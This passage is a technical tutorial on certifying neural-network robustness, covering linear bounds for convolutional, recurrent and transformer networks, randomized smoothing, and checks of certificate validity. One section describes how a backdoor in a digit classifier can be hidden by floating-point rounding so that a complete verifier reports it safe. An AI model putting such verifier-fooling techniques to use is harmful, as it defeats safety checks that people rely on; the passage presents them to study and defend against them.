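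Progress is clear over a longer period. The CIFAR-10 network that was trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, and that Tjeng and colleagues later checked with an exact solver, had a certified accuracy of about 22% at radius 8/255. On MNIST at radius 0.3, AD-CERT certifies 93.98% of the test images, while in the 2018 benchmark at most 49% of the images could have been certified at that radius on the adversarially trained three-layer network.

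Certifiability still has a high price on color images. AD-CERT's networks have the same architecture as their teachers, which makes the cost easy to see:

| Radius | Network | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0 |
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

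The zeros are an extrapolation from ten images, none of which α,β-CROWN could certify within 1,000 seconds. But they show that even the best verifier can do little for a network of this size trained only against attacks. At 8/255, making the network certifiable lowered ordinary accuracy by almost 20 points and accuracy under attack by about 5.

The weight on the interval loss controls this trade-off. In tests on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Melis and colleagues lowered the weight in eight steps from 0.05 to 0.0005. As the weight fell, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

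ReLU networks may not be the best choice at large radii. SortNet, a different architecture whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design, certifies 40.39% at 8/255 and has an ordinary accuracy of 54.84%.

### Choosing a remedy

The first step, before working on the bound, is to run a strong attack at the required radius. If it succeeds, no verifier can certify that image at that radius. If it fails, the next step is to count the unstable neurons at that radius and check how far below zero the bound on the margin is.

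| Situation | What to try |
|---|---|
| The attack finds an adversarial example within the required radius | Retrain for robustness, or accept a smaller radius |
| The certified radius is 10% or 20% too small | Run CROWN as well as Fast-Lin and keep the larger radius |
| The network is deep, and many neurons in its late layers are unstable | Optimize the slopes, including those for the hidden intervals |
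| The optimized bound is slightly below zero, and few neurons are unstable | Split neurons, with β-CROWN or a mixed-integer solver |
| The network has only a handful of inputs | Split the input box |
| The optimized bound is far below zero, and thousands of neurons are unstable | Retrain with an interval loss, then verify with branch and bound |
| Certified accuracy is close to accuracy under attack, but both are too low | Improve the training, since a tighter bound has almost nothing left to gain |

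The seven-layer CIFAR network from the 2018 benchmark probably belongs in the second-to-last row. CROWN raises its average $\ell_\infty$ certificate by 26%, but the improved certificate is still less than half of one 8-bit step per pixel, and the attack's distance is 13 times the certificate. The network has 6,144 hidden neurons and was trained in the ordinary way, so splitting is unlikely to close the gap.

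## Networks outside the fully connected ReLU class

Weng and colleagues derived Fast-Lin for ReLU networks in which every neuron takes input from the whole previous layer. Few deployed networks are built this way, since image classifiers use convolutions, pooling and skip connections, and language models use attention. Most of this restriction comes from the 2018 derivation and its code, and later work removed it without changing the basic method.

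### What the mathematics requires

Substituting linear bounds backward works for any network that computes its output in a fixed, finite sequence of operations, as long as each nonlinear operation lies between two linear functions of its inputs over the range those inputs can take. The slope $u/(u-l)$ and the matrices built from it are specific to the ReLU.

| Operation | How to enclose it |
|---|---|
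| Convolution, average pooling, skip connection | already linear |
| Batch normalization after training | already linear |
| ReLU | two lines |
| Sigmoid, tanh | a tangent and a chord, or two tangents |
| Max pooling | two planes |
| Product of two variables | two planes |
| Softmax | exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, each enclosed in turn |

The original code supports only dense layers. Running it on a convolutional network requires converting the network to an equivalent fully connected one. Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2018) did this for their comparisons in *CNN-Cert*. Weng and colleagues had left convolutions and large ImageNet classifiers to future work.

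### Convolutions as sparse matrices

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of its input. One of the MNIST networks in the CNN-Cert tests has five 3-by-3 filters per layer. Its first layer outputs 26 × 26 × 5 = 3,380 values and its second 24 × 24 × 5 = 2,880. Written as a dense matrix, the second layer has 9.7 million entries, but only 45 entries in each row, or 1.3%, are nonzero, and the whole matrix repeats the same 225 weights.

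Fast-Lin gives a valid bound for a convolutional layer treated as fully connected, but uses nearly all its time and memory on zeros in the weight matrix. CNN-Cert stores the accumulated coefficients as filters. Substituting one 3-by-3 layer into another gives a 5-by-5 filter, the next substitution gives a 7-by-7 filter, and so on. The coefficients stay sparse, but they are no longer shared across positions because the slopes of the linear bounds depend on each neuron's interval.

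For $m$ layers with $n$ filters of width $k$ on an image of width $r$, Boopathy and colleagues give a cost of order $r^2m^6k^4n^3$, compared with $r^6m^2n^3$ for the dense version. The ratio is $(r/mk)^4$, so the advantage disappears once $mk$ is about as large as the image, which is roughly when the accumulated filters cover all of it. The measured times for the $\ell_\infty$ norm show the same trend:

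| Network | Hidden neurons | CNN-Cert | Dense Fast-Lin, relative time | Sparse Fast-Lin, relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers, 5 filters | 3,380 | 0.06 s | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| MNIST, 3 layers, 5 filters | 6,260 | 0.25 s | 15.9 | 9.4 |
| MNIST, 5 layers, 5 filters | 10,680 | 5.0 s | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 5 filters | 14,560 | 13.7 s | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 8 layers, 20 filters | 58,240 | 422 s | – | 0.6 |
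| CIFAR, 7 layers, 20 filters | 76,400 | 432 s | – | 0.7 |

Across all norms, CNN-Cert was 3.4 to 17 times faster than dense Fast-Lin. But a version of Fast-Lin that stores its matrices in sparse form was faster than CNN-Cert on the largest networks, so an ordinary sparse-matrix library would have been the better choice for those.

With Fast-Lin's bounding lines, CNN-Cert gives the same radii as Fast-Lin, apart from rounding. With CROWN's slopes, its radii on purely convolutional networks were 11% to 36% larger. These results are averages over only ten images per network. The CNN-Cert paper describes the operator-norm bound as very loose, but its tables contain exceptions, such as the two-layer MNIST network, where that bound certified an $\ell_1$ radius of 0.987, three times CNN-Cert's 0.327.

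### Pooling, normalization and skip connections

Max pooling outputs the largest of a group of values. For two inputs between 0 and 1, CNN-Cert's planes are

$$\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2\;\le\;\max(x_1,x_2)\;\le\;\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12.$$

When both inputs are 1, the upper plane reaches 1.5, the same overestimate that the triangle relaxation gives for this function.

The looseness shows up in the certificates. LeNet, a small convolutional network for digits, had an average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0120 with pooling and 0.0273 without it. The attack's distances were instead larger with pooling, at 0.171 compared with 0.124 without it. Boopathy and colleagues suggest using such differences to search for more robust architectures, but here the network without pooling probably has the larger certificate because it is easier to bound, not because it is more robust.

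Batch normalization rescales each value by a mean and a variance. These are fixed after training, so the operation is linear and we can merge it into the neighboring weights. A skip connection adds a block's input $x$ to its output. If the rest of the block has accumulated coefficients $A$, the whole block has $A+I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Adding the coefficients before taking the worst case can give a tighter bound. For example, if a block computes $-0.5x$ and the skip connection adds $x$, the sum is $0.5x$, but bounding the two parts separately and adding their intervals gives a range three times as wide.

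On a two-block residual network (one with skip connections), CNN-Cert certified an average $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.0197, and the attack found adversarial examples at 0.0348. That gap is much smaller than on the fully connected digit networks in the 2018 benchmark. CROWN's slopes didn't always improve the bound. With five blocks, they gave an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.0283, while Fast-Lin's parallel lines gave 0.0361.

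### Tangents and chords for smooth activations

The tanh function curves upward for negative inputs and downward for positive ones. If a neuron's interval is entirely positive, the chord between the ends of the curve lies below it and any tangent lies above. If the interval is entirely negative, the chord lies above and any tangent lies below. If the interval contains zero, Zhang and colleagues draw the upper line from the left end of the curve so that it is tangent to the curve at some $d\ge0$, and the lower line from the right end so that it is tangent at some $d\le0$. If the tangent point falls outside the interval, they use the chord. The same rules work for the sigmoid, which has the same shape.

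Suppose we replace both ReLUs in the two-neuron network with tanh, so that

$$g=\tanh(x_1+x_2+0.5)-\tanh(x_1-x_2+0.5)+1.$$

The smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that brings the margin to zero is $\tfrac12\ln 3\approx0.549$. At radius 0.4, both pre-activations again range from $-0.3$ to 1.3. The following calculation gives the bound.

1. The first neuron needs a lower line. A tangent from the right end would touch the curve near $-0.57$, outside the interval, so we take the chord, $-0.291+0.721(z_1+0.3)$.
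2. The second neuron needs an upper line. The tangent from the left end touches the curve at 0.149, which gives $-0.291+0.978(z_2+0.3)$.
3. Substituting both gives $g\ge0.794-0.258x_1+1.699x_2$.
4. The worst input is $(0.4,-0.4)$, where the bound is 0.011.

This barely certifies a radius of 0.4, even though the true minimum margin there is 0.247. The bound is loose because the upper line reaches 1.27 at $z_2=1.3$, where tanh is only 0.86. Any other tangent that stays above the curve is also valid, including the one parallel to the chord, which touches the curve at 0.588. With that line, $x_1$ cancels and the bound becomes 0.244, which is almost exact. The certified radius rises from about 0.405 to 0.54, so Fast-Lin's idea of equal slopes is useful for this tanh network too.

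On trained networks, the bounds can be just as sensitive to the choice of lines. On an eight-layer convolutional network with tanh, CNN-Cert's more accurate lines raised the average certified $\ell_\infty$ radius from CROWN's 0.0051 to 0.0124. For the sigmoid, the gain was only 2%. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, networks with smooth activations took roughly 15% to 40% longer to certify than ReLU networks. Their three-layer tanh network for MNIST had less than half the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius of the ReLU one, but they report no attack on it, so we can't tell whether the network was less robust or the bound was looser.

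### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one frame at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. If the sequence length is known, the network can be unrolled into a feed-forward network with one layer per frame, where every layer has the same weights and receives its own frame as input. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) bound such networks with *POPQORN*, a method that substitutes linear bounds backward through time as Fast-Lin does through layers. Each frame has its own ball of radius $\epsilon$, so the final bound subtracts one dual-norm term per frame.

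Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) are harder to bound because they multiply a sigmoid "gate" by another quantity, as in $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$, and both factors depend on the input. Lines in one variable can't enclose a function of two, so POPQORN uses planes $\alpha v+\beta z+\gamma$ above and below the surface. It finds the planes by gradient descent, which is slow. Certifying 1,000 samples took about four hours on 16 graphics cards for sequences of four frames, and a day for 14 frames.

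These are the average $\ell_\infty$ results for networks that read MNIST digits in several frames:

| Network | Frames | Certified | Attack | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent, 64 neurons | 4 | 0.0219 | 0.296 | 14 |
| Plain recurrent, 64 neurons | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.266 | 20 |
| Plain recurrent, 64 neurons | 14 | 0.0087 | 0.327 | 38 |
| LSTM, 32 neurons | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
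| LSTM, 32 neurons | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| LSTM, 32 neurons | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

More frames loosen the bound much as more layers do. Some of the looseness may be avoidable, because the search that Ko and colleagues describe compares separate bounds on two classes' scores instead of bounding their difference.

### Transformers

A transformer processes all positions of a sequence together. Its attention layers compute a query, a key and a value for each position, each a list of numbers. The dot product of one position's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the values. Queries, keys and values all depend on the perturbed input, so an attention layer multiplies uncertain quantities twice, first queries by keys and then weights by values.

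Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built the first verifier for these networks in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*. They replace POPQORN's gradient descent with planes in closed form. If $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$, and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, then $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ and $(x-l_x)(u_y-y)$ are never negative. Multiplying out gives

$$l_y x+l_x y-l_xl_y\;\le\;xy\;\le\;u_y x+l_x y-l_xu_y.$$

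The gap between the planes is $(u_y-l_y)(x-l_x)$, which is at most the product of the two widths. If both variables range from 0.9 to 1.1, the gap is at most 0.04. Doubling both widths quadruples this maximum, while doubling the interval at a ReLU only doubles the gap, so loose intervals widen the gap more here.

For the softmax, the method bounds each exponential between a tangent and a chord, adds the bounds, bounds the reciprocal of the sum, and multiplies. These steps don't enforce the constraint that the weights add up to 1. If two weights each range from 0.4 to 0.6 and both values equal 1, the output is always 1, but bounding the weights separately allows anything from 0.8 to 1.2. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) describes a later method, based on abstract interpretation, that adds the constraint.

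Attention also makes every output depend on every position, so the number of coefficient matrices grows with the square of the sequence length. Shi and colleagues avoid this by computing bounds forward through the attention layers, as linear functions of the perturbed words only, and substituting backward through everything else. In their tests, this gave nearly the same radii as a fully backward method in about a sixth of the time. In one $\ell_2$ test, their method gave a radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds, compared with 0.947 in 140 seconds for the fully backward method.

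They tested classifiers that decide whether a review is positive or negative. The perturbation moves one word's embedding, the vector that represents it, by up to $\epsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm. The averages over ten sentences per data set, taken over all choices of word, were:

| Layers | Yelp, certified | Yelp, nearest word that changes the answer | SST, certified | SST, nearest word that changes the answer |
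|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Interval arithmetic certified radii too small to be useful, at 0.0003 for one layer on Yelp and less than a billionth for three. The linear bounds certified far larger radii, but these still fell by more than half with each added layer on Yelp.

Only part of the gap in the table is due to the looseness of the bound. The upper limit comes from trying every word in the vocabulary, whereas the certificate covers every point in the ball, and most of those points do not correspond to words. The nearest adversarial embedding may be much closer than the nearest adversarial word.

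Shi and colleagues also simplified the networks by removing the variance terms from layer normalization before training. Layer normalization, unlike batch normalization, computes its variance from the current input, so it isn't linear. They also left out BERT, a pretrained language model, as too hard to bound tightly.

### Bounding any computation graph

For years, each new architecture needed its own derivation and code. The auto_LiRPA library, which Xu, Shi, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, automated this work. It represents a network as a graph of operations, much as deep learning software does to compute gradients. Each type of operation has one rule that turns bounds on its output into bounds on its inputs.

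The library starts at the margin with coefficient 1 and visits the nodes in reverse order. At each node it applies the rule and passes the new coefficients to the node's inputs. If a value feeds several later operations, as at a skip connection, the library adds up the coefficients from all of them before going further. At the input it minimizes the resulting linear function as Fast-Lin does. To support a new operation, a programmer only has to supply its rule.

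The α,β-CROWN verifier uses this library to compute its bounds. The library can also treat a network's weights as uncertain, because the weights are also inputs to the graph.

### How far linear bounds reach

By 2026, architecture was no longer the main obstacle to certifying convolutional and residual networks. In the 2025 verification competition, α,β-CROWN settled every instance for VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, though some instances allowed only one pixel to change. The TinyImageNet residual networks better show what is practical when the whole image is perturbed. In 2018, CNN-Cert took about an hour and a half per image on a seven-layer TinyImageNet network and certified an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only 0.0003.

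Verification of transformers is much further behind. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) says it "still remains at a very early stage". The paper's own method still relies on linear relaxation, and is demonstrated on the product of queries and keys. Vision transformers in the competition's benchmarks have had only two or three layers and classified CIFAR-10 images. If the certified radius kept halving with each layer, the three-layer Yelp result of 0.072 would shrink to about 0.0001 for a 12-layer network such as the smaller BERT. This is only an extrapolation, but it suggests why ordinary language models still cannot be certified.

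Four things set these limits, and a larger computer helps with only one of them.

- **Unstable neurons.** Each one adds slack to the bound, and branch and bound may need to split it.
- **Depth.** The certified radii in the tables for recurrent networks and transformers shrink with more frames or layers.
- **Memory.** The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 100,000 neurons, and an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 input values. Storing a coefficient for every pair would take 60 gigabytes, and the same calculation for the network's first hidden layer, with 3.2 million neurons, gives 1.9 terabytes. Verifiers can process neurons in batches and skip the stable ones, and recent work divides the network among several graphics cards.
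- **Input dimension.** In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the bound subtracts $\epsilon$ times the sum of all coefficients' sizes. For coefficients with the same Euclidean length, that sum can be 14 times larger for an ImageNet picture than for an MNIST digit. This isn't only a weakness of the bound, since an attacker who may change every pixel also gains from having more of them.

### Methods that need less access to the network

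CLEVER avoids these limits because it only samples gradients, but its results on newer architectures give more reason not to treat the score as a lower bound. On the MNIST residual network with two blocks, the average $\ell_2$ score was 0.705, while the attack found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.289. With three blocks, the averages were 1.070 and 0.388. On the recurrent network with 64 neurons and 14 frames, a version of CLEVER adapted to sequences gave an $\ell_1$ score 23% above the attack's distance.

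Randomized smoothing needs even less, just the predicted class, and it does come with a proof. It replaces the classifier with a new one. To classify $x$, the smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to $x$ many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the top class has probability at least $p>\tfrac12$ under this noise, the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

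$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The proof uses the worst network consistent with $p$, which assigns the top class to everything on one side of a flat boundary. Moving the input by a distance $r$ toward that boundary lowers the probability from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$, which stays above one half until $r$ reaches the radius in the formula. The proof doesn't depend on the network's layers, neurons or activations.

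In practice we have to estimate $p$ from samples. A confidence bound gives a value that $p$ exceeds with, say, 99.9% probability, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Sampling also caps the radius. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the bound on $p$ is about 0.99993, which certifies only $3.8\sigma$. More noise raises this cap but makes the images harder to classify.

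The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original network. For the two-neuron ReLU network at the origin, noise with $\sigma=0.25$ leaves the class unchanged with probability 0.9855, which gives a radius of 0.546. With 100,000 samples, we would typically certify about 0.54. The original network's true radius is only 0.5, and its prediction changes at $(0,-0.52)$, where the smoothed classifier's does not. Anyone who wants the guarantee has to deploy the smoothed classifier and evaluate the network many times per prediction.

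Randomized smoothing works on networks too large for linear bounds. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, using a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71% by first removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The guarantee is much weaker for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. If all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture change by the same amount, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5 allows a change of at most 0.0013 per value, about a third of one 8-bit step.

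## Checking that a reported certificate is valid

A certificate might state that a network assigns the same label to every input within 0.1 of some image. Even if the theorem behind the certificate is correct, the certificate can be false, because the program that produced it rounds numbers and may contain bugs. The program may also have checked a slightly different property from the one we care about.

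### Real numbers and rounded ones

The proofs behind the bounds assume exact real numbers. Computers usually keep about 16 significant digits (double precision) or 7 (single precision) and round after every operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In double precision, $10^{20}+2020-10^{20}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, and 2020 if the two large numbers cancel first.

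For a sum of $n$ products $a_ix_i$, added in any order, the rounding error is at most about

$$n\,u\sum_i|a_ix_i|,$$

where $u$ is $2^{-24}$ in single precision and $2^{-53}$ in double. With 1,024 terms, the factor $nu$ is about 0.00006 in single precision and $10^{-13}$ in double. With ordinary weights, a bound of 0.1 on the margin is therefore unlikely to be wrong because of rounding, but a bound of $10^{-7}$ may be. Bisection makes such tiny bounds more likely, because it raises the radius until the bound is barely positive.

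Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for adversarial examples inside balls that a complete verifier had certified. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, on small convolutional networks trained on adversarial examples. The $\ell_\infty$ radius was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just certify it. Reducing the brightness factor by another $10^{-7}$ made the certification fail.
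2. They raised the required margin slightly, so that MIPVerify returned an input in the ball with almost the smallest possible margin.
3. They changed that input by random amounts of up to $2\times10^{-7}$ per pixel without leaving the ball, and kept the changes that lowered the margin.

They attacked five implementations of convolution separately because each rounds differently. With 32 images per data set, that made 320 cases, and they found adversarial examples in 82. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, accounted for 32 of the 82.

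These images were chosen to be borderline. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its loose bound happened to protect it. That protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built such a network, whose output depends on a neuron that never switches on in exact arithmetic. CROWN certified the network, but rounding switched the neuron on and changed the predicted class in all five implementations.

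*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which the rounding error can be arbitrarily large. One neuron adds $\omega$, $-\omega$ and 1, where $\omega$ is at least $2^{54}$. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets 1. A solver that adds the 1 earlier gets 0 and misses the behavior that this neuron controls. With each of three solvers, MIPVerify failed to find the adversarial example in any of the 8,500 parameter settings tested.

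They then used this neuron to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. If the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the network shifts its prediction to the next digit. That pixel is 0 in every MNIST image, so every image has an adversarial example within 0.1. MIPVerify reported an error of 4.38% at that radius, the same as for the network without the backdoor. The correct figure was 100%. The huge weights would look suspicious, but an attacker can replace them with weights of about 2 spread over 50 layers.

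Zombori and colleagues also propose a defense that randomly changes every weight by up to one part in a billion. This left test accuracy at 98.11%. The large weights no longer cancel exactly, so in about half of all cases the backdoor stays off permanently. In one network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The defense works against this construction, but they expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

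### What sound arithmetic costs

A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. DeepZ and DeepPoly already do this, and it suits Fast-Lin, which consists mostly of sums and products. This rounding at least doubles the arithmetic, because every coefficient becomes an interval, and it slightly reduces the certified radius.

The bounds must also allow for rounding in the deployed network. This rounding depends on the order of the network's additions and the precision of its hardware, so Jia and Rinard recommend specifying which implementations a sound verifier's results cover. Switching to Winograd convolution or a lower-precision number format after verification can invalidate the certificate.

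Leaving a safety margin takes less computation, for example by verifying a radius of 0.1 and reporting 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this guarantees nothing, because a network can magnify a rounding error by any factor. The margin makes the certificate valid only if it exceeds a proven limit on the total error.

Exact rational arithmetic would remove the verifier's rounding errors, but it would probably be too slow, and the result would hold only for a network that also computes exactly. Another option is to restrict weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps. If the steps are large enough, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. This requires training a different kind of network, and researchers have studied robust training for such networks much less.

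### Proofs that a second program can check

Sound rounding doesn't protect against bugs. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), verifying a mature verifier directly is close to infeasible because the software is so complex. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much smaller program can check.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes such a proof as a tree of case splits with a list of multipliers at each leaf. Multiplying that case's linear constraints by these numbers and adding the results gives a contradiction, much as a dual solution combines the constraints into a bound.

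The earlier case split for the two-neuron network becomes such a proof at $\ell_\infty$ radius 0.45. The margin $g$ is at least 1 if the second neuron is off and at least $1+2x_2$ if it is on. In the second case, adding twice the constraint $x_2\ge-0.45$ gives $g\ge0.1$. Both bounds contradict the assumption that $g\le0$ somewhere in the ball.

The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover every possibility and that the sums are right. It can do this with exact fractions, and the check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

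We still have to trust the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that the checker built into Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can make rounding errors too. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* describes a newer checker, the first of its kind for neural networks, which its developers wrote and proved correct in a single language.

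Proofs also take time and storage, since the verifier has to record every leaf of a tree that can grow exponentially. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) reduces the work by first verifying a simplified network and producing a proof only if that succeeds. One part of the proof shows that the simplified network covers all behavior of the original, and the other shows that the simplified network is safe.

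### Wrong answers that tests have found

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. If two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organizers run through a reference program.

In 2026, the organizers stopped accepting counterexamples that lie slightly outside the permitted inputs. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. The organizers still award points for a counterexample that misses the output condition by at most $10^{-4}$, but they don't use it to penalize a tool that certified the instance.

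The regular track of the 2026 competition had 1,135 penalized answers. Of these, 955 came from Agate (an unfinished prototype), 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. The total combines false results with missing counterexamples, so it isn't a count of false certificates.

This system catches a false certificate only if someone has a counterexample or already knows the answer. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound. A similar result in 2026 deserves caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and no tool found a counterexample. ACT received full marks, although the organizers had penalized it ten times on other benchmarks. Its score doesn't establish whether its additional proofs are valid.

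Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this problem by training networks with known adversarial examples hidden inside the balls. One part of the training loss makes the network misclassify the chosen points, and another makes it resist attacks elsewhere. They kept 206 of these points, in 26 small networks, after checking that strong attacks couldn't find them. These attacks included AutoAttack and projected gradient descent with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. In two of the networks, the hidden points were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary.

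Any proof for one of these balls must be false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both produced false proofs for networks with average pooling, and when they split on neurons, they did so for all nine balls of one network. The cause was a bug in auto_LiRPA, the bounding library that both tools use. The library handled pooling windows that overlap or leave gaps as if they did neither, so it gave wrong bounds for them without a warning. The developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's 2023 version gave false proofs for a tanh network and for vision transformers, and the cause is still unknown.

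α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT shared the faulty code, so their agreement was no protection against its errors. A second verifier is a much better check if it computes its bounds independently.

### Which question the verifier answered

A radius means nothing without the pixel scale. The same change of eight steps in an 8-bit image has a different size on each of these scales:

| Scale of the network's input | $\ell_\infty$ radius |
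|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 8 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0314 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.0627 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 0.1255 |

Subtracting a mean doesn't change the radius, but dividing by a standard deviation does. A reported radius of 0.03 in the units of the last row is 0.0075 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than two 8-bit steps. If each color channel has its own standard deviation, the ball becomes a box with unequal sides, and no single radius describes it exactly.

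The norm matters just as much: for a 784-pixel image, an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only about 0.0036.

Some verifiers also restrict the ball to valid pixel values. Jia and Rinard do this, as do Zombori and colleagues. For a black pixel and a radius of 0.1, the range becomes 0 to 0.1 instead of −0.1 to 0.1. The restriction is legitimate if the deployed system can't receive values outside the valid range, but a radius for the restricted ball isn't comparable with one for the full ball.

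We also need to know whether the certificate is targeted or untargeted, and whether it is for the predicted label or the true label. Jia and Rinard use the network's prediction, so even a misclassified image can have a certificate. Zombori and colleagues use the true label, which rules out certificates for misclassified images.

A certificate for the network's input may not hold for the original image if preprocessing happens outside the verified model. Suppose the certified radius is 0.003 at the network's input, but the software first rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 1/255. A change of 0.0001 in the original image can push a pixel across a rounding threshold, which moves the network's input by about 0.0039, outside the certified ball. To avoid this, we can include the preprocessing in the verified model or prove a limit on how much it enlarges a change.

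For text, the verifier may check only the smaller part of the system. The competition's safeNLP benchmark covers small classifiers that receive 30 numbers per sentence from a separate language model. The verifier checks a box around the numbers for a set of rewordings. A new rewording with the same meaning may produce numbers outside the box, in which case the certificate doesn't cover it.

File formats cause mismatches too. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the competition's format for properties, had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed subtly. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar.

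### Average radius and certified accuracy

Classifiers with the same average radius can have very different certified accuracies. Here are invented radii for three classifiers, each tested on the same five images and correct on all of them:

| Classifier | Invented certified radii | Average | Certified accuracy at 0.05 | At 0.10 | At 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
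| B | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.42 | 0.10 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 | 0.10 | 80% | 60% | 40% |

Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier's time limit. Ladner and colleagues tested two CIFAR-10 networks at radius 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The standard-width network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and 6.58% of the images timed out. The wider network had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, and 14.33% timed out. If both networks were robust on every image that timed out, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, so we can't tell which network is more robust.

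The margin of error in a reported certified accuracy also depends on the number of test images. For a certified accuracy of 66%, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point with 10,000 images and 9 points with 100.

### What a valid certificate leaves out

A certificate covers the ball around one input. Certified accuracy extends this to a test set, but for a new image we need either a new certificate or the assumption that the image resembles those in the test set.

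A certificate also covers only one kind of change. Moving a white digit one pixel sideways can turn black pixels white, which is a change of 1 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, far outside the usual balls. Verifiers can handle other changes if someone describes them mathematically. One competition benchmark puts an image generator in front of a digit classifier to represent shearing, so the guarantee covers only the distortions the generator can produce. Another benchmark covers camera movements, but some of its ranges are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter.

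Finally, the certified answer may be wrong. A network that always answers "7" has an unlimited certified radius on every image, including images of other digits. A radius can also be too large to be desirable. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the gray image whose pixels are all 0.5, so no network can be both correct and robust at that radius on images of two different digits.

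### A checklist

1. Confirm that the number comes with a proof. A CLEVER score doesn't, and a randomized smoothing certificate applies to the smoothed classifier with a stated probability of error.
2. Compare the verified model with the deployed one, including the weights, preprocessing and numerical precision.
3. Convert the radius to original pixel units. Note the norm, any cut to valid pixel values and which rival classes the certificate covers.
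4. Run the deployed network on the original input and check that its answer is both the certified one and correct.
5. Run a strong attack inside the certified ball, using the deployed implementation. Start some runs from the input where the verifier's bound is lowest. Any success exposes an error in the arithmetic, the code or the specification, but a failure proves nothing.
6. Check how far the bound on the margin is above zero, and whether the verifier rounds outward. If the network comes from someone we don't trust, insist on sound arithmetic that covers the deployed implementation.
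7. If the stakes justify it, check the proof with an independent checker, or repeat the verification with a tool that doesn't share the first one's bounding code.
8. For a whole classifier, ask for certified accuracy at the required radius, with the number of test images, misclassifications and timeouts.
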